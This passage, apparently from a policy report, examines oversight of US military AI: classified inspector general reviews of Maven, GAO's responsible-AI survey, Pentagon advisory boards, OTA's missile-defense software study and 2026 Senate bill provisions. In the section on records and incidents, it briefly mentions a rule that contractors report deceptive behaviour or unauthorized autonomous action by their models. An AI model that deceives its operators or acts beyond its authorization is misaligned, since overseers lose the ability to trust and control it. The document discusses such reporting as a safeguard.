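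The *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* came out in February 2026, but the public can't read any of it, and the inspector general offers no redacted version. Its public entry lists one open recommendation, but the text of the recommendation is also classified, so voters can't tell whether it concerns a serious flaw or a paperwork problem. An assistant secretary with the right clearance should ask for the report.

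In June 2026 the inspector general's office started checking whether the department had acted on the office's earlier recommendations. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers five reports. Two are classified, two are about quantum technologies, and one reviews the CDAO's policy documents. The five do not include the evaluation of AI products that the office had said it would consider.

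### Has anyone reviewed AI targeting in 2026?

As of early December 2026, neither body appears to have published a review of AI-assisted targeting in that year's operations. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that the number of targets reached 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. A reviewer could use the approval logs to test whether they kept up.

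Even readers with a clearance can't answer the question from the inspector general's evaluation of Maven, because the evaluation came out about two and a half weeks before the war began on February 28.

The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development have since begun a joint review of the war (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). Their first report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (Inspector General, 2026), was posted on September 14 and covers the period up to June 30. Its main chapters deal with the mission and its resources, American losses and supplies, and diplomatic and economic activity. They include an estimate that the war had cost the Pentagon $33.4 billion by late June. None of the chapters is about targeting or AI.

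In May 2026 the inspector general also began evaluating how US Southern Command, which is responsible for most of Latin America, chooses and approves targets. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but evaluators who follow a target from first report to final approval would presumably notice any software that ranked it.

The Pentagon has also internally investigated the mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school in the town of Minab, which killed at least 123 children on the first day of the war. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in that unreleased review. By this account, old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline makes a stronger claim, since it blames only AI. Until the Pentagon releases the review,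 people outside it can't tell how much the software mattered.

Outside researchers have had to work on older cases. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the software arrived, but the software may not have caused the increase, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began.

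### GAO's October 2026 report

GAO published the broadest public review of military AI on October 14, 2026, after about two years of work. A Senate committee had asked GAO to examine "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

#### The responsible-AI tenets

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary turned these into six tenets for people who build and buy AI:

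- governance, meaning that somebody oversees AI projects and answers for them;
- warfighter trust, which depends on training, testing and real-time monitoring;
- product and acquisition lifecycle, or managing AI's risks all the way from design to use;
- requirements validation, which means considering those risks when the department writes down what a system must do;
- a responsible-AI ecosystem, meaning cooperation with companies, universities and allies;
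- an AI workforce with the right skills.

A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned them to offices across the department. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

The tenets aren't binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the department has signaled that people should follow them. The Pentagon also presented them as a way to go faster, reasoning that soldiers will adopt AI sooner if they trust it.

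#### The survey

GAO sent questions to ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, imagery and weapons of mass destruction. Each answered for one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which reports these answers:

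| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Did the project's requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 said yes, 3 didn't know |
| Did guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | 9 said yes |
| Did guidance set up oversight activities, or begin to? | 7 said yes |

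In the first row, the six teams that identified risks had at least looked for them, as they should under the tenets. The four teams that found none are more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or had barely begun. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out to NPR, and that could also explain why some officials didn't know about monitoring.

The four projects without matching requirements could have a problem that is hard to fix later, because contractors build to the requirements and testers check against them. If the Army never asked for a low false-alert rate, the colonel's contractor can meet every requirement with software that often reports tractors as tanks.

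According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the report, the Marine Corps said in a written answer that the department's responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force said in another that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. So program staff could want to follow the tenets but lack the tools or information to do it.

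#### What ten answers can show

GAO warned that its results don't generalize to the whole department. Ten projects are less than 3 percent of the 378 the department had reported, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be consistent with anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects giving that answer. A random sample of ten would also have a 35 percent chance of missing a problem that affected one project in ten.

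Ten answers are enough to disprove a claim about every project. An official who tells Congress that all military AI projects have requirements based on the tenets is wrong, because four of these ten did not when GAO asked. The assistant secretary can also ask the colonel the survey's questions about the system in question.

The answers come from officials describing their own projects, and saying that someone will monitor a system is easier than paying for the monitoring. They also cover the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy and the war with Iran.

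#### Staff, meetings and unfinished tasks

GAO's figures on the CDAO are stronger evidence than the survey, because they don't depend on a sample:

- A 2023 memo had authorized ten posts for the division in charge of Responsible AI, including an ethicist. In February 2026 three had people in them. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization.
- The Responsible AI Working Council, which is supposed to let the services share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.
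- In April 2026 the CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 tasks, or 45 percent, as unfinished almost four years after the plan came out.

The CDAO said that the council had stopped meeting because of other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. It was reasonable for the same few people to take on that work, which suggests that the meetings lapsed for lack of staff. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The survey took place almost entirely during the gap, which may explain some of the poor answers.

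The council still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thought the council could lapse again. The count of 29 unfinished tasks gives a small training document the same weight as a department-wide testing process, so it doesn't mean that the Pentagon is 55 percent of the way to responsible AI.

#### The department's response

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's duties and meeting schedule, and that it deal with the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The Pentagon agreed by email with both recommendations to the CDAO. On October 22 a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon hadn't yet implemented either. Only eight days had passed, but the Pentagon didn't answer when NPR asked when it would implement them.

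The charter should be easy to write, and the department has a record of producing documents when auditors ask for them. Hiring seven people would better show whether it agrees with the auditors, but its officials had already told GAO that the hiring probably wouldn't happen.

### Why an audit seldom shows whether a model works

Auditors usually compare what an organization did with what its rules required. For the colonel's software, they could confirm that the Army wrote a test plan, kept the secret images away from the contractor and trained its gunners. The Army could have done all of this and six of every seven alerts at the front could still be false. The software could also work well even if the program's paperwork was terrible.

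GAO's report on buying AI is similar. GAO staff studied 13 purchases, four of them at the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements. They found that agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, such as which contract terms secured the right to test a product. Collecting those lessons would help future buyers, but the finding doesn't show whether any of the 13 products was accurate. In some cases, companies had offered AI before the agency had written any specific requirement for it, so an auditor would have little to measure the product against.

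The rules can also change during an audit. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy defines Responsible AI as using models without suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. By that definition, a program could become more responsible by replacing a model whose maker restricts autonomous killing. Auditors can report the change, as GAO did, but the secretary has the authority to make it.

Audits are also slow. The Maven evaluation took 17 months and GAO's October report took about 25. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, an audit of a particular model will nearly always describe an old one. Audits work better for councils, staffing and record-keeping because those change slowly.

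Still, auditors could examine performance more often than they do. GAO's framework of key practices for federal AI covers monitoring systems in use, and Congress could ask auditors to report on results as well as procedures. Suppose auditors drew 100 alerts at random from the logs of the colonel's software and had analysts compare each with later footage. If 14 were correct, the share of all alerts that were correct would probably be between 8 and 22 percent. The auditors could tell that most alerts were wrong without understanding the neural network.

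That check would work only if the unit kept its logs and footage. It also wouldn't reveal how many tanks the software had missed, because a missed tank leaves no alert to sample. To count those, the auditors would have to search footage that had triggered no alert, or ask testers to run a trial with a known number of tanks.

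## What do advisory boards and outside scientists contribute?

Auditors can check 100 of the software's alerts against later footage without understanding neural networks, but working out how the Army should test such software requires that understanding. The Pentagon gets some of this expertise from advisory boards, whose part-time members include scientists, executives and retired officers. A board studies a question and recommends an answer, which the department can ignore.

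### What a board can do

The Pentagon had two main technology boards until January 2026, when Hegseth merged them into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, wrote detailed technical studies, and the Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, brought in ideas from business. The new board's *Charter* (2026) sets out what it may do.

The board works on questions that the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering gives it in writing. It doesn't advise on individual purchases, so it couldn't tell the assistant secretary whether to buy the colonel's software. It could study how the Army should test target-recognition software in general, if one of those three officials asked. It can't compel testimony or veto a program.

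The under secretary, Emil Michael, has a lot of influence over the board. He sets its topics. He also reviews the list of possible members in consultation with the department's White House liaison, according to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026). The secretary or deputy secretary then appoints the members. The under secretary typically signs and distributes the finished reports. Because the CDAO also reports to Michael, he is in charge of adopting AI and can decide whether the board asks if adoption is going too fast.

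The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires boards like this one to have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, and open their meetings and records to the public, with exceptions for classified matters. Those exceptions can cover a whole meeting, as they did when the merged board met in closed session for three days in May 2026. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) stated that the classified material was too intertwined with the rest to separate. Members also have to disclose their finances, but usually only to ethics officials, so voters can't check what members own.

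### How the Pentagon got its AI principles

The five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 began with a protest at Google. In 2018 some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Google's parent company.

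The Defense Innovation Board took 15 months to prepare its *AI Principles*, which describes three roundtables, two public listening sessions, almost 200 pages of public comments, and a classified session that tested the draft against intelligence about how armies might use AI. More than 100 experts contributed, including AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The Arms Control Association, for instance, wanted autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators.

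The Defense Innovation Board voted on its draft principles in public at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. The draft said that systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate" if they behaved in unintended ways, and some members thought this left too much to chance. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that technical problems hampered the debate on this "off switch question" and that five of the twelve members were on the phone. The members settled on "human or automated" deactivation and approved the principles unanimously. Members of the public had a chance to influence the text earlier, but at the meeting they could speak only after the vote, for two minutes each, and the rules barred the board from replying.

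Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, with changes that become clear from comparing the board's text with the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*:

| Principle | What the board proposed | What the department adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People answer for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its development, deployment and use | No mention of outcomes; people must use "care" as well as judgment |
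| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | Tests cover safety, security and "robustness" | Tests cover safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" deactivation | An ability to deactivate, without saying by whom or what |

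Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said that lawyers made most of the changes and kept the "spirit and intent" of the original, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Some edits arguably strengthened the text. The board wrote that the department "should" do these things, and the final version says it "will". Shanahan also pointed out that the phrase "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts". It could include the colonel's gunner, though the department decides who is relevant.

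The loss of "robustness" seems more serious, because a detector can be effective in the conditions its developers defined and still fail the first time it snows.

The change to the off switch probably matters less than it appears to. The phrase "human or automated" would have allowed a weapon that only a computer could stop, and Directive 3000.09 already had more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Still, the department's lawyers privately removed a phrase that the members had debated in public. The adopted wording is close to the draft that some members had found too weak.

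#### What force the principles had

The board's advice was non-binding, as Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted at the time. Esper's approval made the principles department policy, but they remained very general. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean many things.

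Some of the board's 12 accompanying recommendations were more practical. It wanted benchmarks comparing AI systems with human performance, and a ranking of AI uses by risk, so that mature, low-risk software could move quickly while riskier systems got more scrutiny. An assistant secretary could have used either the benchmarks or the ranking to question the colonel.

The principles led to the responsible-AI tenets of 2021, but GAO later found that projects followed the tenets unevenly. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 doesn't mention the principles, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). A former defense official told the publication that such policies are "window dressing" as long as testing standards stay high. That is partly right, since a trial in the snow would reveal much more about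 the colonel's software than the word "reliable" does. But the principles gave auditors a standard that the department had accepted, and GAO relied on it for its survey questions. The principles were also easy to abandon, because a secretary who dislikes them can stop mentioning them.

### Longer studies and permanent staffs

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy" and to look at how people and machines divide up particular tasks. This is good advice for anyone whom an officer tries to reassure by citing such a level. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but also called for new ways to test software that learns. DOT&E issued its manual on testing AI eight years later and still left out systems that learn by trial and error.

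Congress, which had closed its own technology office in 1995, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and Schmidt chaired this body too. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, arguing that countries could lawfully use properly tested ones if a human authorized their use. It also supplied draft legislation, which gave it a more direct route to influence than the Pentagon's boards had. But Congress had asked it how to advance AI for national security, so its support for more AI is weak evidence that the country needed more.

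RAND and IDA have permanent staffs and run federally funded research centers for the Pentagon. These centers have access to sensitive data that ordinary contractors don't. In return, they mostly can't make products or compete with companies for work, so they have no targeting software to sell. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a RAND study requested by Congress, found that methods for testing AI were nowhere near good enough to ensure that safety-critical systems would work.

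These centers are probably the best outside source for an assistant secretary who needs raw data examined, but they depend on the Pentagon for money and access. When Hegseth ended contractor support for DOT&E in 2025, IDA's work for the office stopped within days. An analyst who has seen that happen may hesitate to give a secretary bad news, although IDA and RAND have both published unwelcome findings.

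### Advisers with something to sell

The merged board's members receive travel expenses but no pay, so most of them earn their living elsewhere, often in organizations that work for the Pentagon. Its chair, Milan Nikolich, is a senior staff member at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a major defense research contractor. Nikolich also led the Pentagon's research on AI and other technologies, according to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Milan (Mitch) Nikolich*. This background is the reason to ask for Nikolich's advice, but it also creates a possible conflict of interest.

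Critics of the boards worry that members with industry ties will recommend buying what their own firms sell. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, which had many members from technology and finance, called for a bigger budget for the Pentagon unit that helps nontraditional firms win military business (Albon, 2025, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). That may well have been good advice, but companies that some members had run or invested in stood to benefit from this kind of spending.

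Several members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked for companies that could expect to sell more if the Pentagon adopted AI faster. They included Oracle's chief executive, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google. The commission also kept its meetings closed until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the open-meeting law applied to it.

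Ethics rules work better against narrow conflicts of interest than broad ones. Federal law generally bars board members from working on matters that affect their own finances, and the merged board avoids advising on individual purchases. But an exemption lets advisory committee members work on general policies that affect their employer only as one of a group of similar companies. A drone company executive therefore can't help choose the winner of a drone contract, but may be able to advise the Pentagon to buy more drones.

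Defenders of the boards reply that few people outside industry understand the technology well enough. This is truer of the largest AI models than it was of most AI in 2019, because companies build nearly all of them. It is less true of testing, since a statistician who had never worked for an AI company could find the problem with the colonel's 94 percent. The board that wrote the AI principles also included two university professors, the roboticists Daniela Rus and Missy Cummings.

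An industry engineer who has trained large models can explain why they fail under new conditions, but has no special knowledge of whether the Army needs one this quarter. Boards could hear evidence from companies and let only members who don't profit from sales vote on buying more. They would lose some informed votes but still have the companies' evidence.

An assistant secretary can also give advice more weight when it goes against the adviser's interests. Suppose half of all systems are ready, and an adviser with a stake in sales endorses every ready system and 90 percent of the unready ones. Out of 200 systems, the adviser would endorse 190, of which 100 would be ready, so an endorsement would raise the chance that a system is ready only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The adviser would reject the other 10, none of them ready, so a rejection would be much stronger evidence about a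 system's readiness than an endorsement.

### Dismissals and a merger

Defense secretaries under both parties have dismissed advisory board members. In late 2020, the first Trump administration removed several members of the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy. In early 2021, President Joe Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, suspended nearly all the advisory committees and dismissed the members the department had appointed, as ordered in the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* calls the sequence a "tit-for-tat".

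By the time Hegseth took office in January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board had lost its chairman, Michael Bloomberg, and several other well-known members. Six members remained, according to Breaking Defense's *Despite high profile exits, most defense business, innovation board members intact* (2025). On April 23 Hegseth dismissed everyone on the boards his department had been reviewing. The Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) cites a need for "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". For the review, the department had asked each board's sponsor for a single page on how the board's advice had helped the country and how it fitted the president's goals.

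The Intercept's *Hegseth Purges Defense Advisory Board After MAGA Came For It* (2025) links the dismissals to an attack on the Defense Policy Board that aired shortly beforehand on Tucker Carlson's show. The review had begun in March, so the broadcast probably didn't prompt it but may have influenced the outcome.

Hegseth appointed a new Defense Policy Board in June 2026. Its members include the investor Marc Andreessen, according to sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026). Andreessen's venture capital firm has backed Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

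The Department of War merged the two technology boards to replace "overlapping groups" with one fast source of advice, according to its *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The boards did overlap somewhat, and a busy secretary may find a single board easier to use. But a civilian who doubts the board's advice can no longer ask the other board for a second opinion.

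The merged board has 33 members from military, academic and business backgrounds. Aerospace America reports that the board's first two topics are a missile test range on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and how to organize the secretary's office to support better software. Neither is a study of AI. The old boards had recently looked at generative AI, but as of early December 2026 the new one doesn't appear to have announced a study of it.

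### Advice or cover?

Will Roper, a former member of the Defense Innovation Board, told Aerospace America that such boards can be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger", depending on things like the members' effort and whether the Pentagon's leaders welcome the advice. Leaders can also welcome advice for the wrong reason, as when a secretary who has already decided to buy something asks a board how to buy it faster, then cites the report as independent support for the purchase.

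The wording of a board's assignment is often the best clue to which question its report answers. In January 2024, a Pentagon official gave the Defense Innovation Board a task called *Aligning Incentives to Drive Faster Tech Adoption*. Civilian leaders are entitled to decide that they want faster adoption and to ask experts how to achieve it. But nobody should use the resulting report as evidence that faster adoption is better, because the official asked the board how to speed up adoption, not whether to do so.

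The Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot was much more informative because it dealt with specific failures and called for changes to a system the Army was already using.

The AI principles fall somewhere in between. The Pentagon had already decided to use AI and wanted to reassure the engineers it needed, so drafting them gave that decision some cover. But it hadn't decided what the principles would be, and critics of military AI had a real chance to argue about them.

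The assistant secretary should find out whether a board examined trial data on the colonel's software or only heard briefings, and whether it finished before the Army decided. A board that has heard only the colonel's briefing knows no more about the software's performance than the assistant secretary does, however distinguished its members.

A board's published advice may not show whether its members disagreed, but minutes can, where they are public. Minutes from 2019 record the argument about the off switch, which isn't apparent from the five principles. A draft guide for members on the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's website includes a question about how to register a dissenting opinion, but the answer reads "NEED CONTENT". The draft is also missing details about parking, so the page is probably unfinished and doesn't reflect a policy against dissent.

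## What can legislatures demand, in the United States and elsewhere?

Congress can make advice binding by putting it into law. If an advisory board told the Army to test target-recognition software in snow, the secretary could ignore the advice, but the Army would have to run the tests if Congress required them by law. Congress could also withhold funding for the software until the Army ran them. But most members of Congress know even less about the software than the civilian officials who oversee it, so they may not know what to demand.

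### What each tool can test

| Tool | How Congress could use it on the colonel's software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Require trials in named conditions, approval logs or a review before fielding | It is slow, and the Pentagon interprets the wording |
| Money | Withhold funds until the test results arrive | Soldiers go without the software if it does work |
| Confirmation | Get a nominee for a senior post to commit to a testing policy | The Senate can't enforce the promise after the vote |
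| Hearings | Question the Army, the contractor and a critic about the same figures | The majority party controls the witness list and the subpoenas |
| Required reports | Get regular figures on errors, accidents or a rival's forces | The Pentagon writes the reports |

Congress can use laws and required reports to check claims about reliability and human control, because it can specify the records it wants to see. The necessity claim is harder to check this way, since most of the evidence is secret intelligence. Still, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, provides for a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips add to China's military capabilities. Members could compare that assessment with a briefing about a rival's progress.

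Cutting off a weapon's funding is a drastic step, so Congress often restricts smaller sums. One section of the bill would let the Air Force secretary's office spend only 85 percent of its travel money until it delivers an overdue missile strategy. Two others would limit travel money for Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. These limits put pressure on officials without taking equipment from soldiers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds many such travel limits and reporting requirements in the Senate version.

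Hearings work best when members can question experts who disagree, as they did with the Army and its critics over the Patriot missile in 1992. The minority party has much less power to arrange this. In October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing on AI in military operations, including the rules for keeping AI-related documents and the contracts with suppliers (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). If the department refuses such a request, minority members normally can't issue a subpoena.

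### When Congress had its own engineers

In the 1980s Congress could take technical questions to its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Founded in 1972, the OTA had about 200 staff, many of them scientists and engineers. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work.

The Strategic Defense Initiative was President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Computers would have had to track thousands of warheads and decoys, tell them apart and assign weapons to them in about half an hour. In 1985 the Pentagon set up a panel on the computing problem and paid its members $1,000 a day. One of them, David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Navy, soon resigned and explained why in eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

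Parnas argued that software is harder to test than most other engineered products. If a bridge holds 10 tons and 20 tons, it will almost certainly hold 15, so a few trials cover many cases. In software, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers usually deal with this by fixing the faults that appear when people use the program. A missile defense would have no such period of use before its first real battle, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The designers would also have to guess what Soviet decoys looked like. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting it.

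One of the essays was about AI, which at the time often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. Parnas thought these programs would be even less trustworthy, because their programmers developed them by trial and error and couldn't say exactly what they would do in a new situation. The same is true of the colonel's neural network, though it learned from pictures instead of rules.

The rest of the panel disagreed. In their December 1985 report, they attributed the problem to the contractors' designs, which relied on tight central coordination. If many battle stations could fight almost independently, engineers could test one station at a time, and a failure in one wouldn't bring down the others. Parnas replied that the stations would still need one another's data about the same attack. They would also share mistaken assumptions about decoys, so they could all fail together.

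Other supporters said that the defense didn't have to be perfect, and pointed to the telephone network, which ran on enormous programs with known faults and rarely stopped working. Parnas hadn't demanded perfection, so this was a good answer to other critics but not to him. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), OTA pointed out that the telephone network improves because people make real calls on it every day, whereas no one could test the defense against a real nuclear attack beforehand.

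OTA judged that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90 percent of its performance, the first time it was used in a war. OTA gave no figure for the probability and had no data from which to calculate one, so this was expert judgment. But the experts had nothing to sell, and they had listened to both sides. A senator with no training in software could learn from the report which parts of the dispute were technical, and then decide how much risk of failure to accept.

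The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed three years later because of a timing error that showed up only after long use. It was the kind of fault Parnas had described, though one fault in one battery can't prove that a much larger system would have collapsed.

Secrecy limited OTA's usefulness to the public. Voters could read about the software, but the chapters on an equally important question, whether the defense could survive an attack on itself, appeared only in the classified version.

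#### After 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own budget. They closed OTA the following September, saving about $22 million a year. Some thought it was biased, partly because of its work on missile defense. Others said that its studies arrived too late to affect votes and that other agencies could do the work. The complaint about speed was fair, and it would be more serious now, when the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days. But the saving was small. Without adjusting for inflation, it equals about 0.002% of the $1.1 trillion in the Senate's defense spending bill for 2027.

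Several bodies now share the work that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used to do. The Congressional Research Service explains policy to members of Congress, and the Government Accountability Office's science team publishes technology assessments. Committees also borrow scientists on fellowships for a year or two. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the gap OTA left, recommended strengthening these bodies instead of reviving OTA.

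That is probably enough to explain how a neural network works. It is less clear who would spend two years on OTA's question of whether anyone could ever have good reason to trust a particular planned system. GAO has the access and some of the staff, so it could do this if Congress asked. But the Senate's bill would repeal a requirement for GAO to review missile defense programs, an odd choice while the administration is planning the Golden Dome missile shield.

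### The Senate's rules for military AI

That same bill contains the most ambitious attempt to put limits on military AI into American law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting it in June 2026 and approved it 18 to 9. According to the Arms Control Association, its AI provisions largely follow a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrow heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted these provisions. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

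#### Human judgment and responsibility

The committee's text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the undefined phrase from Directive 3000.09. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Under the text, this includes supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that restores manual control.

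O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Kelly's provision would keep humans involved in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. This probably overstates its effect, because the Pentagon has always read "appropriate levels of human judgment" as allowing weapons that choose their own targets. Kelly's original proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines ultimate human responsibility as an ability that a human has. The colonel's gunner is able to reject any alert, but a law that requires only that ability wouldn't help much if the gunner has five seconds to use it.

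Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, addresses this problem more directly. It calls for each system to have accountable individuals, and its design rules cover weapons that use AI to "prioritize" or "recommend" targets as well as those that attack them. The colonel's detector might still not be covered if the Army called it an information tool.

#### Review and testing

The committee would also put the directive's senior review into law. Pentagon civilians can rewrite a directive with the secretary's or deputy secretary's agreement, as President Trump has ordered them to do, but only Congress can change a statute. A statute would therefore protect the review from a secretary who finds it inconvenient. It would also make mistakes harder to fix, so Congress should be sure it wants the exemptions before enacting them.

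DOT&E, the independent test office, would have to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", enemies who change their methods to defeat them. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Without the staff to carry out this legal duty, the office could issue approvals that mean very little, so the effect of the committee's rule depends on how much money Congress gives the office.

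#### Records and incidents

Perhaps the most useful requirement is that systems record the data and "logic" behind their choice of targets. Most of the checks that auditors and testers could make on the colonel's software depend on logs, which the Army might not otherwise keep. Even a neural network's developers can't fully explain a single alert, so it isn't obvious what its "logic" is. A workable rule would list what to save, such as the image, the software version, the confidence score, the threshold and how long the soldier took to respond.

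The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The raw count could mislead Congress. If one brigade reports 30 incidents and another reports 3, the first may have worse software, use the software ten times as often, or have more honest officers. Congress would need to know how many times each unit used the system. It would also have to make sure that reporting a near miss doesn't damage an officer's career.

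Another section would require companies with large AI contracts to tell the secretary about deceptive behavior by their models, or any unauthorized autonomous action, if it could materially affect national security or military work. For acute risks, they would have to report within 72 hours of learning about the problem, and the secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress could therefore hear about a dangerous flaw within ten days, without waiting for an audit. The company would still decide, at least at first, what counted as concerning.

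#### Nuclear weapons and surveillance

The text would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill. It is less clear whether the text would cover software that warns a president of an incoming attack, and a false warning could be as dangerous as a machine authorized to launch weapons itself.

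The bill would also prohibit using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association finds these protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. Even so, the committee was considering the question Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over, and legislation is a much better way to settle it than a contract.

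### The House version and the stalled bill

The House version puts less emphasis on restrictions, and Field describes it as friendlier to industry and innovation than the Senate's. Draft text from the House Armed Services Committee's panel on technology would create a central register of places that can test weapons, set up regional test hubs and expand a trial of near real-time monitoring of weapon systems. These measures would complement the Senate's rules, because an order to test autonomous weapons is of limited use without suitable places to test them.

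The House also wants to strengthen the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982. Under that law, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a major program goes over budget, and must then cancel it, restructure it or certify it again. The watchdog group POGO (2026) says enforcement has been poor, but the idea would still be worth copying for AI. If the colonel's program costs too much, the law may require the Army to explain why, but no similar requirement applies if the share of correct alerts falls from a half to a seventh.

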